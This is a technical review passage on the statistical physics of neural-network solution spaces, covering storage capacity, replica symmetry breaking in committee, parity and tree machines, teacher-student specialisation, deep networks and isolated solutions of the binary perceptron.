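Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained ReLU and erf networks with 10,000 weights by gradient descent on random labels. They varied the load from 0.2 to 4.8 and the ratio of inputs to hidden units from 0.5 to 50, with ten training sets for each combination. The theory assumes far more inputs than hidden units. The ratio of 50, which gives about 14 hidden units and 707 inputs, comes closest to meeting that assumption.

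For ReLU, the final loss at every ratio rose abruptly at a load of about 2.5. For erf, the results depended on the ratio, and the limit was about 3.8 at a ratio of 50. Both limits lie below the one-step capacities. A solution above those capacities would have refuted the theory, but failing to find one supports it only weakly, because the algorithm may miss solutions that exist. Nishiyama and Ohzeki suspect that the algorithm gets stuck in local minima once replica symmetry has broken. If so, it does not get stuck as soon as the symmetry breaks, because the ReLU networks still trained successfully at more than twice the load where that happens.

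The experiment better supports the division of labour. As the load grew, $(K-1)c$ approached $-1$ for both activation functions, as predicted. At low loads it was higher, which Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute to the finite size of the networks. They did not measure $q$ and $d$, which would have required comparing several networks trained on the same data, so the separation of the copies remains untested for these activation functions.

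### What remains when copies count as one

Counting all copies as one solution hardly reduces the number of cells, as with the parity machine's mirror copies. A fully connected committee with 100 inputs, three hidden units and 150 patterns has about $10^{90}$ cells, and counting each set of six copies as one still leaves more than $10^{89}$. The reduction matters even less as $N$ grows, because the number of cells grows exponentially with $N$ while $K!$ does not depend on $N$. At this load of 0.5 patterns per weight, though, the cells almost certainly all belong to one component.

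The large regions are a better measure of how much solutions differ, and copies cannot account for all of them. Counting one copy instead of all $K!$ changes $\frac{1}{NK}\ln V$ by at most $\frac{\ln K!}{NK}$, which vanishes for large $N$. If the copies were the only separate regions, the replica-symmetric calculation within one ordering would be correct, and ReLU networks would have a capacity of 5.50. The one-step calculation gives 3.81 instead, so the solutions within one ordering are also split into regions. In the wide ReLU and quadratic networks, this splitting begins at the same load as the separation of the copies, so there is no range of loads where the copies are the only separate regions. Networks with few hidden units may have such a range.

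Tree networks give the clearest evidence, because they break replica symmetry without any exchange of units. Malzahn and Engel attribute this to the different internal representations that can produce the same outputs. For a tree committee machine with three hidden units at capacity, they find an overlap of about 0.64 between corresponding units of solutions in different regions. Two such units give the same sign on about 72% of new random inputs, and the two committees give the same answer on about 68%, although they agree on every training pattern. In the parity machine, the overlap is zero and agreement on new inputs is no better than chance. By contrast, copies of a fully connected network that differ only in the order of their hidden units agree on every input.

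## Smooth activation functions and deeper networks

With sign units, the table of hidden signs determines every output. Most practical networks instead use graded hidden units, whose output also depends on the size of the input sum. When this sum rises from −0.01 to 0.01, a sign unit's output jumps by 2, while a ReLU's rises by only 0.01.

One can still tabulate the signs of the hidden sums, and for ReLU units this table shows which units are active on which patterns. For a given table, the output unit's input is linear in the weights, so the solutions that share the table still form a convex set if the lengths of the weight vectors can vary. But the table no longer determines whether the labels are right, because that also depends on the sizes of the sums.

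The borders between cells also matter less. The total changes continuously with the weights, so a solution on a border still classifies every pattern correctly after a small step to either side. Counting cells therefore gives much less information about graded networks. But the overlap of two random solutions remains meaningful, and replica symmetry can still break.

### A wide tree as a single unit

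Take a tree with many hidden units, an activation function $g$ and fixed output weights of +1 and −1. For a random input, the total that reaches the output is a sum of many independent terms, so it is close to normally distributed. Two solutions give two such totals, and only the correlation between them affects how often both networks get a random pattern right. This correlation is the effective overlap,

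$$\tilde q(q)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\,[g(x),g(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}\,[g(x)]},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are standard normal variables with correlation $q$. In a single unit the two totals have correlation $q$ itself. The single unit's replica-symmetric volume formula therefore carries over, with $\tilde q$ in place of $q$ in the term for the patterns. The other term still contains $q$, because it measures how common similar pairs of weight settings are, and that does not depend on the activation function. Like Nishiyama and Ohzeki's calculation for fully connected networks, this one assumes far more inputs than hidden units.

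| Hidden units | Effective overlap $\tilde q(q)$ | Slope at $q=1$ | Symmetric capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $q$ | 1 | 2 |
| erf | $\arcsin(2q/3)\,/\arcsin(2/3)$ | 1.226 | 2.451 |
| ReLU | $\left[\sqrt{1-q^2}+q(\pi-\arccos q)-1\right]/(\pi-1)$ | 1.467 | 2.934 |
| Quadratic | $q^2$ | 2 | 4 |
| Sign | $\frac2\pi\arcsin q$ | infinite | infinite |

### Why the slope sets the capacity

Near capacity, all solutions are very similar, so the relevant values of $\tilde q$ are those for $q$ close to 1. At $q=0.99$, the effective overlap $\tilde q$ is 0.986 for ReLU units and 0.910 for sign units. Two such ReLU networks disagree on about 5% of new random inputs, and two such sign networks on about 14%.

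The reason is that a small change of the weights affects the two kinds of unit differently. Suppose it shifts each hidden sum by a small amount $\delta$. The output of each active ReLU unit then changes by $\delta$, so the mean squared change is of order $\delta^2$. Most sign units do not change at all, but a fraction of order $\delta$ flip by the full amount of 2, so the mean squared change is of order $\delta$, which is much larger. Since $1-q$ is itself of order $\delta^2$, this gives

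$$1-\tilde q\approx1.467\,(1-q)\ \text{ for ReLU},\qquad 1-\tilde q\approx\frac2\pi\sqrt{2(1-q)}\ \text{ for sign units}.$$

Near $q=1$, the term for similar pairs grows as $\frac{1}{2(1-q)}$, as in a single unit, and the term for the patterns falls as $-\frac{\alpha}{4(1-\tilde q)}$. If $1-\tilde q$ equals a slope $s$ times $1-q$, the two terms balance at $\alpha=2s$, which is the symmetric capacity. With sign units, the term for the patterns falls only as $1/\sqrt{1-q}$, so the term for similar pairs outweighs it at any load and the volume never reaches zero. The capacity of the sign committee therefore grows without limit as hidden units are added. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina pointed out this difference in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks* (2019), where they found, to their surprise, that the capacity of wide ReLU trees stays finite.

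Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, turned the observation into a general rule. They wrote the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when the input is normal. If a share $p_k$ of the function's variance comes from the polynomial of degree $k$, then

$$\tilde q(q)=\sum_{k\ge1}p_k\,q^k,\qquad \tilde q'(1)=\sum_{k\ge1}k\,p_k .$$

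The slope equals the average degree, and the symmetric capacity is twice that. A linear unit has average degree 1, so any nonlinearity raises the capacity. The sign function has an infinite average degree because its jump spreads its variance over so many high degrees. The capacity is finite whenever the activation function has no jumps and both the function and its derivative have a finite mean square for normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets these conditions despite its kink.

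A very steep smooth activation function approximates a step function. For $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(10x)$, the slope formula gives a replica-symmetric capacity of about 13.6, but much of this value is an artefact of assuming replica symmetry. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan showed that when the replica-symmetric capacity is large, the one-step capacity grows at most as its logarithm.

The comparison between activation functions also changes if the network must meet a safety margin. With a margin of 1, the symmetric capacity of the ReLU tree is about 0.37, compared with 0.52 for a single unit. The ReLU tree's total has a variance of only 0.34, so the same margin is harder to meet. Scaling up the outputs would remove part of the difference.

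*Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis* (Stojnic, 2024) bounds the capacity of treelike networks of any width without using the replica method. For ReLU and quadratic units, unlike sign units, the bound is highest with two hidden units and falls to a constant as the network gets wider.

### Capacities with full symmetry breaking

In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi solved for the hierarchy of solutions without limiting the number of overlap values. They covered four activation functions, including swish, a smooth variant of ReLU.

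| Load in patterns per weight | ReLU | tanh | erf | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica symmetry breaks | 1.721 | 1.753 | 1.720 | 1.806 |
| Capacity, symmetric | 2.934 | 2.356 | 2.451 | 2.424 |
| Capacity, one-step | 2.664 | 2.306 | 2.375 | 2.386 |
| Capacity, full symmetry breaking | 2.650 | 2.305 | 2.373 | 2.384 |

The replica-symmetric estimate of the capacity for ReLU is about 11% too high, while the one-step estimate is only 0.5% too high. Both errors are smaller for the other activation functions. One step of symmetry breaking is therefore enough for estimating the capacity, but not necessarily for describing how the solutions are arranged.

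To find the capacity, Annesi and colleagues approximated the continuous case with 100 steps and calculated how fast the logarithm of the volume falls as the required margin increases. This rate becomes infinite at capacity, so they took its inverse, which falls along a nearly straight line, and extended that line to zero. Neither the straight-line behaviour nor the replica calculation behind it has been proved. "Exact" in the title means the result no longer depends on cutting off the number of overlaps.

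Baldassi and colleagues first reported a one-step capacity of 2.92 for ReLU because their numerical solver had converged to the symmetric solution. They later corrected the value to 2.6643, which agrees with Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan. They also placed the onset of symmetry breaking at a load of 0.615, far below the 1.721 in the table. The table's value looks right, because at a load of 0.615 the quantity that signals instability in the de Almeida–Thouless test has reached only about a third of its critical value.

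The uncorrected onset of 0.615 would have made ReLU units seem far more prone to symmetry breaking than sign units, for which Baldassi and colleagues give an onset of 2.988 in a wide tree. With the corrected value, symmetry in the ReLU tree breaks at 65% of capacity, close to the roughly 60% in sign networks with three hidden units. Graded outputs therefore don't remove the effect or bring it on unusually early.

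They also allow solutions to compute different functions. In the one-step calculation for ReLU at capacity, solutions from different regions have an overlap of 0.757 in each hidden unit. By the formula for $\tilde q$, they disagree on about 25% of new random inputs. The figure is about 24% for erf and about 47% for quadratic units, so two quadratic-unit solutions that agree on every training pattern are almost unrelated on other inputs.

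### Overlaps at every scale

When $q(x)$ varies continuously, the overlaps between pairs of solutions take a continuous range of values. Suppose, as an invented example, that $q(x)$ equals 0.7 up to $x=0.2$, rises steadily to 0.9 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. Then 20% of randomly drawn pairs of solutions have an overlap of 0.7, half have an overlap of 0.9, and the remaining 30% are spread evenly over the values in between.

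We can sort these solutions into groups in which any two members have an overlap of at least 0.75. Raising the threshold to 0.76 splits some of them into smaller groups, and the splitting continues as the threshold rises to 0.9. In the one-step picture, every threshold between $q_0$ and $q_1$ gives the same groups, so we can count them without choosing a particular threshold. In the continuous picture, the number of groups depends on the threshold, and no value between the two ends is more natural than another. To say how many kinds of solution a ReLU tree has, we therefore have to state how similar two solutions must be to count as the same kind.

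In the calculations by Annesi and colleagues, the smallest and largest overlaps separate gradually once the load exceeds the onset. The largest approaches 1 at capacity, with $1-q$ shrinking as the 1.416th power of the distance to capacity. Overlaps fill the whole range between the smallest and largest, so typical solutions have no overlap gap. This removes one reason for expecting well-separated regions, although overlaps alone cannot show whether the solutions form one connected piece.

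### The jamming point

At capacity, the solution space has shrunk to a point and the weights cannot move without causing an error. Jammed spheres, packed so tightly that none can move, are in a similar state. In *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models*, Franz, Hwang and Urbani (2018) tested how far the similarity goes. They trained small trees on random patterns, starting with a margin too large for any solution to exist and lowering it until the last errors disappeared.

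In the parity and ReLU networks, the number of patterns exactly at the margin equalled the number of weights at every load tested. The count of repairs for sign networks also gives a limit of one such pattern per weight. In the committee with erf units, the two numbers were equal only above a load of about 1.75. Below it, fewer patterns were at the margin, as in a single unit, and replica symmetry held.

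The other patterns cluster near the margin. The number within a small distance $h$ of it grows roughly as $h^{0.59}$, whereas it would grow as $h$ if they were evenly spread. Franz and colleagues found the same exponents in all their networks, which match those for hard spheres in infinitely many dimensions. Their theory links these exponents to continuous symmetry breaking. This supports the suspicion that the one-step form stops being exact for the parity machine near capacity.

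These results are for networks with fixed output weights. Franz and colleagues mention a concurrent study in which all the weights could change. In that study, fewer patterns were at the margin and the exponents seemed to be different, so the match with spheres may not extend to ordinary trained networks.

### Several hidden layers

With more than one hidden layer, the similarity of two solutions can differ from layer to layer. In *From complex to simple*, Yoshino (2020) calculated the similarity in each layer for a network with $L$ layers of weights and $N$ sign units per layer, including the output. The network must map $M$ random input patterns to $M$ random output patterns. Each pattern has $N$ labels, so the equivalent of the load is the number of labels per weight, $M/(NL)$. The results depend mainly on $M/N$, the number of patterns per unit of width.

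The calculation treats the hidden signs as variables alongside the weights and requires each layer's signs to follow from those of the layer before. Each layer then interacts directly only with its neighbours and has two overlaps of its own, one for its weights and one for its signs on the training patterns. The data fix the signs at the input and output, so all solutions have identical signs there.

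As long as $M/N$ is below 2.03, two random solutions have zero overlap in every hidden layer, and replica symmetry holds. At 2.03, the layers next to the input and the output change. Their overlaps become positive and take a continuous range of values, while the layers further in stay at zero. At 15.9, the second layers from each end follow. For layers still deeper, Yoshino fits the threshold for the $l$-th layer from either end by

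$$\frac MN\approx2.7\,e^{1.03\,l},$$

so each further layer requires about 2.8 times as many patterns. In a network with 20 layers, the first two thresholds correspond to about 0.1 and 0.8 labels per weight.

The splitting is also more elaborate near the input and output. After the second threshold, the outermost layers have roughly two levels of grouping and the next layers have one. In the middle layers, all solutions still have zero overlap with each other. The groupings match across layers, so solutions grouped together in the second layer are also grouped together in the first. Two networks can therefore have similar weights near the input and output but zero overlap in the middle layers.

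The data constrain the first layer most, even though many free layers lie between it and the output. Yoshino's explanation is that some settings of the outer weights leave many more possibilities for the hidden layers beyond them than others do. A random draw from the solution space therefore nearly always gives one of the settings that leave more possibilities.

### Problems with the layered picture

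The 2020 theory neglects loops. In a fully connected network, one unit affects two units in the next layer, and both affect the same unit in the layer after that. The two paths form a loop and make the signals correlated. In *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (2023), Yoshino calls the earlier approximation uncontrolled and invalid for full connectivity. The paper instead gives each unit only $c$ inputs, picked at random from the $N$ units in the previous layer, with $c$ large but far smaller than $N$. A given loop then closes with a probability of about $c/N$, which goes to zero. Random wiring also removes the copies of a solution that come from exchanging hidden units. Ordinary networks don't have this wiring, so the theory is at best an approximation for them.

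The 2023 results are for labels generated by a teacher network with the same architecture. Theory and simulation both show strong similarity near the ends of the network and little in the middle, which supports the layered profile. They do not test the layered symmetry breaking, because replica symmetry holds in this setting.

For random labels there is a more serious problem, which follows from the perceptron counting formula. A unit with $N$ inputs can produce at most $C(M,N)$ different rows of signs on $M$ patterns, whatever the layer before it does. All $NL$ units together can therefore produce at most $C(M,N)^{NL}$ combinations of rows, and each combination gives one table of outputs. There are $2^{NM}$ possible tables. The network can almost never produce a random one if

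$$\frac MN> L\log_2\left(\frac{eM}{N}\right).$$

With 20 layers, this puts the capacity at no more than about 180 patterns per unit of width. Yoshino's formula places the change in the fifth layer at about 465, and the paper describes free middle layers in a 20-layer network at 4,000, but no solutions exist at either load. The paper also infers that capacity grows exponentially with depth, whereas the bound allows growth only slightly faster than linear. The same bound holds for random wiring, with $c$ in place of $N$. The first few thresholds lie below the bound and may be correct, but the theory cannot be right for random labels at the higher loads.

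Yoshino also ran simulations at low loads, mainly with 10 layers of 5 to 45 units. Two copies of a network started with the same weights and hidden signs, then changed at random at a temperature low enough to allow few errors. Their overlap fell fastest in the middle layers and slowest near the ends, consistent with the theory, but it eventually tended to zero in every layer. This decay took longer in wider networks, so permanent splitting might appear at infinite width, though networks this small cannot show it. The input and output ends also behaved differently, whereas in the theory they are mirror images.

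### Deep networks trained on images

In *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for the same structure with real data. Their networks had 10 layers of 5 to 40 units and learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with up to 98% test accuracy. As in Yoshino's theory, the hidden activities were free variables, and a penalty pushed them towards the values the weights would produce. The researchers simulated the motion of the weights and activities as if they were particles at a very low temperature.

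In the middle layers, weights from different runs had overlaps scattered around zero. Near the output, the distribution of overlaps had two peaks, a lower one from runs with different starting points and a higher one from copies that had split off from the same run. Huang and colleagues attribute the separate states to the exchange of hidden units. They also found groups within groups among copies from one run, and they take this as support for the hierarchy in the theory.

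The evidence that the middle layers are free is more convincing than the evidence that the solutions form a tree. The method that sorted the copies into groups produces a tree from any data, so finding one is weak evidence of symmetry breaking. The copies also shared their early history, and the researchers found that the outer layers had not reached equilibrium by the end of the simulation. The copies may therefore be similar partly because they had not had time to drift apart. With at most 40 units per layer, it is hard to tell such slow movement from true symmetry breaking.

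Slow movement can also occur without a glass-like landscape. In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) trained deep networks on two standard image datasets, with random noise added to gradient descent. At low temperatures the networks aged as glasses do, changing more and more slowly over time. But the relaxation time stayed finite at every temperature above zero, and, unlike particles in a glass, the weights did not get temporarily trapped in small cages.

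*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (2025) uses replica symmetry breaking to describe a single set of weights, which gives no direct information about the other solutions. It takes the connections of a Hopfield network, a network of mutually connected units, from one given feed-forward network. The replicas are states of this Hopfield network rather than different weight settings that fit the same data.

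Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that the assumptions behind early comparisons between deep networks and spin glasses remain unverified for practical architectures. They also cite Nguyen's proof that in deep networks with piecewise-linear units, such as ReLU, and far more weights than the data require, all the weight settings whose loss is below any given level form one connected set. This rules out the split into disconnected islands that Yoshino describes as broken symmetry, so any clusters of solutions in these networks must be joined.

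## When the labels follow a rule

Two networks that fit the same random labels often disagree on new inputs, and with enough patterns no network fits at all. Neither problem need arise if the labels come from a rule that the network can express. In the teacher-student setting, a teacher network with randomly drawn weights labels the patterns, and a student network of the same design has to reproduce the labels. The teacher's weights always fit, however many patterns there are, so the main question is how large a set of other weights also fits. How well the student has learned the rule is usually measured by the generalisation error, the probability that student and teacher disagree on a new random input.

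If the student is a random draw from the solution space, then the teacher, given only the patterns and labels, is another such draw. Monasson and Zecchina accordingly find that a student has the same overlap with the teacher as with another student. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical physics of deep learning* that this matching also prevents replica symmetry breaking. For a single unit, the overlap rises smoothly with the load $\alpha$, and at high loads the error falls as about $0.62/\alpha$.

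### The parity machine

A parity machine's output is the product of the signs of all its hidden units. A student that only slightly resembles the teacher therefore predicts hardly better than chance, so learning cannot start gradually.

Monasson and Zecchina analysed a tree with many hidden units that learns from a teacher's labels. Below a load of $\ln K/\ln 2$, the solution space consists of about $e^{N(\ln K-\alpha\ln 2)}$ cells. A random solution has zero overlap with the teacher and an error of one half. All $2^P$ labellings are equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the teacher's labels from random ones. Above that load, only the teacher's cell and its mirror copies remain, and the error is about $0.62/\alpha$.

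The threshold is the storage capacity for random labels, which can be explained by counting information. For a randomly drawn teacher, Monasson and Zecchina's formulas imply that the table of hidden signs holds about $\log_2(\alpha K)+0.25$ bits per input when $\alpha K$ is large. Each label supplies at most one bit, so the labels supply at most $\alpha$ bits per input. With a thousand hidden units and a load of 5, the table holds 12.5 bits per input and the labels supply 5, so about $2^{7.5N}$ cells remain. The two amounts become equal at a load of about 14. This is higher than $\ln K/\ln 2$ because smaller terms still matter at this size.

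The size of a single cell determines the error above the threshold. Within the teacher's cell, each hidden unit gives the teacher's sign on all $P$ patterns, or $\alpha K$ patterns per weight. By the single-unit result, it is wrong on about $0.62/(\alpha K)$ of new inputs. A wrong sign from any one of the $K$ units reverses the product, so the network is wrong on about $0.62/\alpha$ of new inputs. With a thousand hidden units, the error drops from 50% to about 4% at the threshold.

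For three hidden units, the change is less complete. The jump occurs at a load of 3.2, because its condition is the same as the one for the onset of one-step replica symmetry breaking with random labels. The student is then in the teacher's region, which still contains many cells. With an overlap of roughly 0.9 in each hidden unit, the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.3.

### The committee machine

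Each hidden sign in a committee is correlated with the majority, so even a slight resemblance to the teacher improves the student's predictions. Schwarze and Hertz found in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (1992) that the error of a large tree committee falls smoothly, as $1.25/\alpha$ at high loads. At a load of 10, corresponding hidden units of student and teacher have an overlap of about 0.993 and disagree on about 4% of new inputs. The outputs disagree on 12.5%, because the vote is often so close that a few differing signs change the majority.

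For loads well above 1 and well below $K$, the number of cells is still exponential in $N$, and Monasson and Zecchina obtain roughly $(K/\alpha)^N$. Extending this formula, they estimate that only one cell remains at a load of about $K$, where the error changes from $1.25/\alpha$ to $0.62/\alpha$. They say a rigorous proof would require extending the calculation to loads comparable to $K$.

The number of cells seems unlikely ever to fall to one. In a committee of three at a very high load, every solution is close to the teacher. The first two units disagree on half of the patterns, and there the third decides the output. On the other half they agree, so the third unit may have either sign. Only half of the patterns therefore constrain the third unit, which doubles the range available to each of its weights. The same holds for the other two units, so the solution space is about $2^N$ times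 as large as a typical cell, however many patterns one adds. The error is still $0.62/\alpha$, because each unit is wrong twice as often as it would be within one cell, but its mistakes change the output only half the time.

All of these solutions have nearly the teacher's weights and differ only in hidden signs that do not affect the training outputs. The data can therefore determine the network's internals even when more than one table remains.

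### Specialisation

In a fully connected network, any student unit can take the part of any teacher unit. Schwarze and Hertz compared all the student's units with all the teacher's in a large committee. At low load, each student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit. The student has then learned only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and its error levels off at

$$\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\approx0.206,$$

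which is the error of a single perceptron with that sum as its weights.

At a higher load, solutions in which each student unit closely matches one teacher unit dominate. The error drops suddenly at this specialisation transition, then falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Tree committees with continuous weights don't have this transition, because their units cannot be exchanged.

Schwarze and Hertz used the logarithm of the average instead of the average of the logarithm, an approximation that is exact only when training tolerates many errors. Their result is therefore better evidence for the jump than for the load at which it occurs. Later work supports the jump. Nishiyama and Ohzeki, citing Aubin and colleagues (2018) among others, report that specialisation is sudden for sign and erf units and gradual for ReLU units. The copies of a solution separate in the same way when the labels are random.

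The transition changes which state is most probable given the data, but an algorithm may not find that state. In Schwarze and Hertz's calculation, the unspecialised state remains locally stable at every load. A random learning process that starts without specialisation first settles in this state, and the time it needs to escape grows exponentially with $N$.

A similar trap appeared in simulations of a tree committee with weights of +1 and −1. At a moderate noise level, the theory predicts that the teacher's exact weights become the favoured solution at a load of 1.98, while a poor solution stays locally stable up to 3.56. The simulations used networks with nine hidden units and 75 inputs, slowly adding patterns in some runs and removing them in others. Around the transition, the error depended on whether patterns were being added or removed, as it would if the network tended to stay in its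 current state.

### Networks as wide as their input

All these calculations assume far fewer hidden units than inputs. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) treats a hidden layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and their later paper extends the theory to several layers. The teacher's output is now a real number with added noise. The student's weights are drawn at random, and settings that explain the data better are more likely to be drawn.

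With $d$ inputs, the number of weights and the number of patterns both grow as $d^2$. The teacher's function is the sum of a linear part, a quadratic part and parts of higher order. The linear part has $d$ coefficients and the quadratic part about $d^2/2$, so a student can learn something about both without identifying any hidden unit. The cubic part has about $d^3/6$ coefficients, too many for the data to determine individually. The student can learn it only by finding the teacher's hidden weights, which generate all the coefficients. Before this specialisation, the cubic and higher-order parts act as noise.

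For an odd activation function such as $\tanh(2x)$ there is no quadratic part, and the error stays constant until the transition. If the hidden weights are normally distributed and all output weights are 1, the theory in Barbier and colleagues reduces to a short formula for the load at which it occurs:

$$\alpha_{\rm sp}=\min_{Q}\ \frac{-Q-\ln(1-Q)}{\ln\dfrac{\Delta+g(1)}{\Delta+g(1)-g(Q)}} .$$

Here $Q$ is the overlap between matching hidden units, $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise, and $g(Q)$ is the covariance between the higher-order parts of the two networks' outputs. The numerator measures how rare weights with overlap $Q$ are, and the denominator measures how much better they explain the data. For $\tanh(2x)$ with $\Delta=0.1$, the minimum is at a load of about 3.5. At that load, $Q$ jumps from 0 to about 0.83, and the share of the output variance that the student fails to predict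 falls from about 16% to 9%.

Unequal output weights spread the transition over a range of loads. Hidden units with larger output weights affect the labels more, so the student learns them first. In an example with two output weight strengths, the student learns the weaker units only at a load of about 10.

The theory is not rigorous, but simulations agree with it well. Barbier and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weight settings by simulating the motion of a particle through weight space. In networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, runs that started at the teacher's weights had errors close to the predicted ones. These runs test whether the specialised solutions exist and how well they predict, but not whether an algorithm could find them without the teacher.

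For quadratic hidden units with normally distributed weights, a rigorous result rules out specialisation, but Barbier and colleagues' equations, solved numerically, predict it when there are fewer hidden units than inputs. The researchers suspect numerical error, because the quantity they maximise is almost flat there.

### What the algorithms found

The same sampler behaved differently when it started from a random state. Barbier and colleagues ran it at a load of 5 for $\tanh(2x)$ and 6 for ReLU, where theory favours the specialised solution. The error fell quickly to the value predicted without specialisation and stayed there for a long time. The number of steps needed to leave this plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

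Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, had the same difficulty at a load of 10 with almost no noise. For $\tanh(2x)$ it stopped near the lowest error possible without specialisation, and for ReLU it stopped at twice the corresponding error. A single random draw is expected to have twice the error of the average prediction of many draws. A third algorithm matches the unspecialised prediction in a reasonable time, but it cannot specialise because it is designed to use only the linear and quadratic parts.

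This is evidence of a gap between what the data determine and what practical algorithms find, but it does not prove that every fast algorithm must fail. The gap may depend on the teacher. The slow escape appeared when the output weights took only one or a few values, but Barbier and colleagues' tests of hardness were inconclusive when the weights were normally distributed.

With two hidden layers, part of the solution can be easier to find than the rest. At a load of about 5.3, the sampler got stuck in a state where the first layer had specialised and the second had not. Adam stopped before either layer had specialised. In the theory, the first layer also specialises first, since the second layer's weights can match the teacher's only if the first layer's already do.

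### When the function does not fix the hidden units

In the specialised solutions, a student that learns the teacher's function also learns the teacher's hidden units, up to their order and any reversals of sign. This requires an activation function that allows no other changes to the units that leave the output the same, and a student with no more hidden units than the teacher.

Quadratic units violate the first condition, because rotations among the weight vectors of units with equal output weights leave the output unchanged. Barbier and colleagues describe a case without label noise in which a student with normally distributed weights learns the teacher's function perfectly but does not recover the teacher's hidden weights. Restricting the weights to +1 or −1 rules out most rotations and makes specialisation possible again.

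A student larger than the teacher violates the second condition. A fully connected committee of five can copy a committee of three exactly if its two extra units have opposite weight vectors, because their votes then cancel whatever direction the vectors point in. In a parity machine, two extra units with identical weights also leave the output unchanged, because the product of their signs is always +1. If the output weights can vary, a student can also split one teacher unit into two units with the same incoming weights and divide the output weight between them in any proportion. In each case, a continuous range of student weights matches the teacher on every possible input.

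These constructions show that such solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. Barbier and colleagues used Adam to train ReLU students on 160,000 patterns labelled by a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. The students were the same size as the teacher or larger, and the load was 8 for a student of the same size and 1.6 for one with 500 hidden units. The student of the same size stopped at twice the best unspecialised error, and the one with 500 units stopped at about 1.2 times that error. Averaging the predictions of five separate samples would also give 1.2 times the best unspecialised error, and Barbier and colleagues suggest that the large student in effect contains five such samples. The extra units improved the predictions, but training still did not reach the specialised solution.

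The theory does not yet cover students that differ in size from the teacher. The teacher is then not a typical draw from the student's solutions, so the argument that rules out replica symmetry breaking does not apply.

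## Which solutions learning algorithms reach

The replica calculation describes typical solutions, but training may reach atypical ones. Where gradient descent stops depends on the initial weights, the loss function and the step size.

Researchers understand this difference best in the binary perceptron, a single unit whose $N$ weights can only be +1 or −1. It has no hidden layer, but restricting the weights is enough to make the problem non-convex. In 1989 Krauth and Mézard used the replica method to predict a capacity of about 0.833 for random labels. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model*, still described even the existence of a sharp threshold as open. According to Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Ding, Sun and Huang have since confirmed the predicted value.

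### Isolated solutions

If 10,001 weights, each +1 or −1, correctly classify 5,000 patterns with inputs of +1 or −1, the weighted sums are odd numbers, typically around 100 in size. For about 80 of the patterns, the sum has the right sign but a size of only 1. Reversing one weight moves every sum up or down by 2, so it breaks each of these 80 patterns with probability one half. The probability that all 80 stay correct is about $2^{-80}$, or $10^{-24}$, so with only 10,001 weights to reverse, almost certainly no single reversal gives another solution.

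Reversing $k$ weights moves the sums by about $2\sqrt k$. As $k$ grows, this puts more patterns at risk of misclassification, but there are also many more sets of $k$ weights to choose from. When $k$ is a small enough fraction of $N$, the first effect outweighs the second. Huang, Wong and Kabashima predicted that, at every positive load, a typical solution differs from every other solution in at least a fixed fraction of its weights, a property called strong freezing.

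Earlier proofs covered only a symmetric version of the model, in which each sum must be small instead of having the right sign. In October 2026 Gong and Li proved strong freezing for the original model, at every positive load and every margin. With probability approaching 1 as $N$ grows, all but a fraction $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ of the solutions have no other solution within $\delta N$ reversed weights, where $c$ and $\delta$ are positive constants that depend on the load. The result holds for any independent inputs with mean zero and variance one.

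The estimate with 80 patterns is not a proof, because it treats the solution as a fixed weight setting. A random draw picks from the $Z$ solutions of a particular training set, and $Z$ is typically far below its average. Gong and Li avoid having to control $Z$. If $R_r$ is the share of solutions with another solution within $r$ reversed weights, they show that

$$\langle R_r\rangle\le 3\sqrt P\,\sum_{k=1}^{r}\binom Nk\,e^{-P\Delta_k/2},$$

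where $\Delta_k$ is the probability that a random pattern is right for one and wrong for the other of two weight settings that differ in $k$ places. For normally distributed inputs and zero margin, $\Delta_k\approx\frac2\pi\sqrt{k/N}$. With a million weights and a load of 0.5, the bound puts the average share of solutions that have another one within 200 reversed weights below $10^{-59}$.

The proof draws the number of patterns from a Poisson distribution, so patterns that exclude different sets of weight settings occur independently. Each extra pattern can only remove solutions, so it can eliminate a given neighbour of a solution but can never lower $1/Z$. The neighbour's survival and a large $1/Z$ therefore tend not to occur together, and the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. Summing over all solutions then removes $Z$ from the bound. Gong and Li report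 that the AI model GPT-6 proposed the Poisson step.

Although the solutions are isolated, any two drawn at random have a single predictable overlap at every load below capacity. Replica symmetry therefore holds in the sense used so far, as it does in the parity machine at low load. Physicists call this arrangement frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking because they treat each isolated solution as a region that has shrunk to a point.

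### Rare dense clusters

Zecchina and Perrupato compare this landscape to a golf course, where nothing around a hole helps one find it. The best algorithms still find solutions up to loads of about 0.75 to 0.77, according to Stojnic's *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025), although one would expect every fast algorithm to fail on such a landscape.

Algorithms have been proven to work only at lower loads. Kim and Roche proved in 1998 that a method based on repeated majority votes works at loads below 0.005. Li, Schramm and Zhou raised the limit to 0.1 in 2025, and Jo and Lee raised it to 0.32747 in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (2026). Jo and Lee's algorithm sets the weights one at a time, before seeing the inputs that belong to later weights, and never revises a choice.

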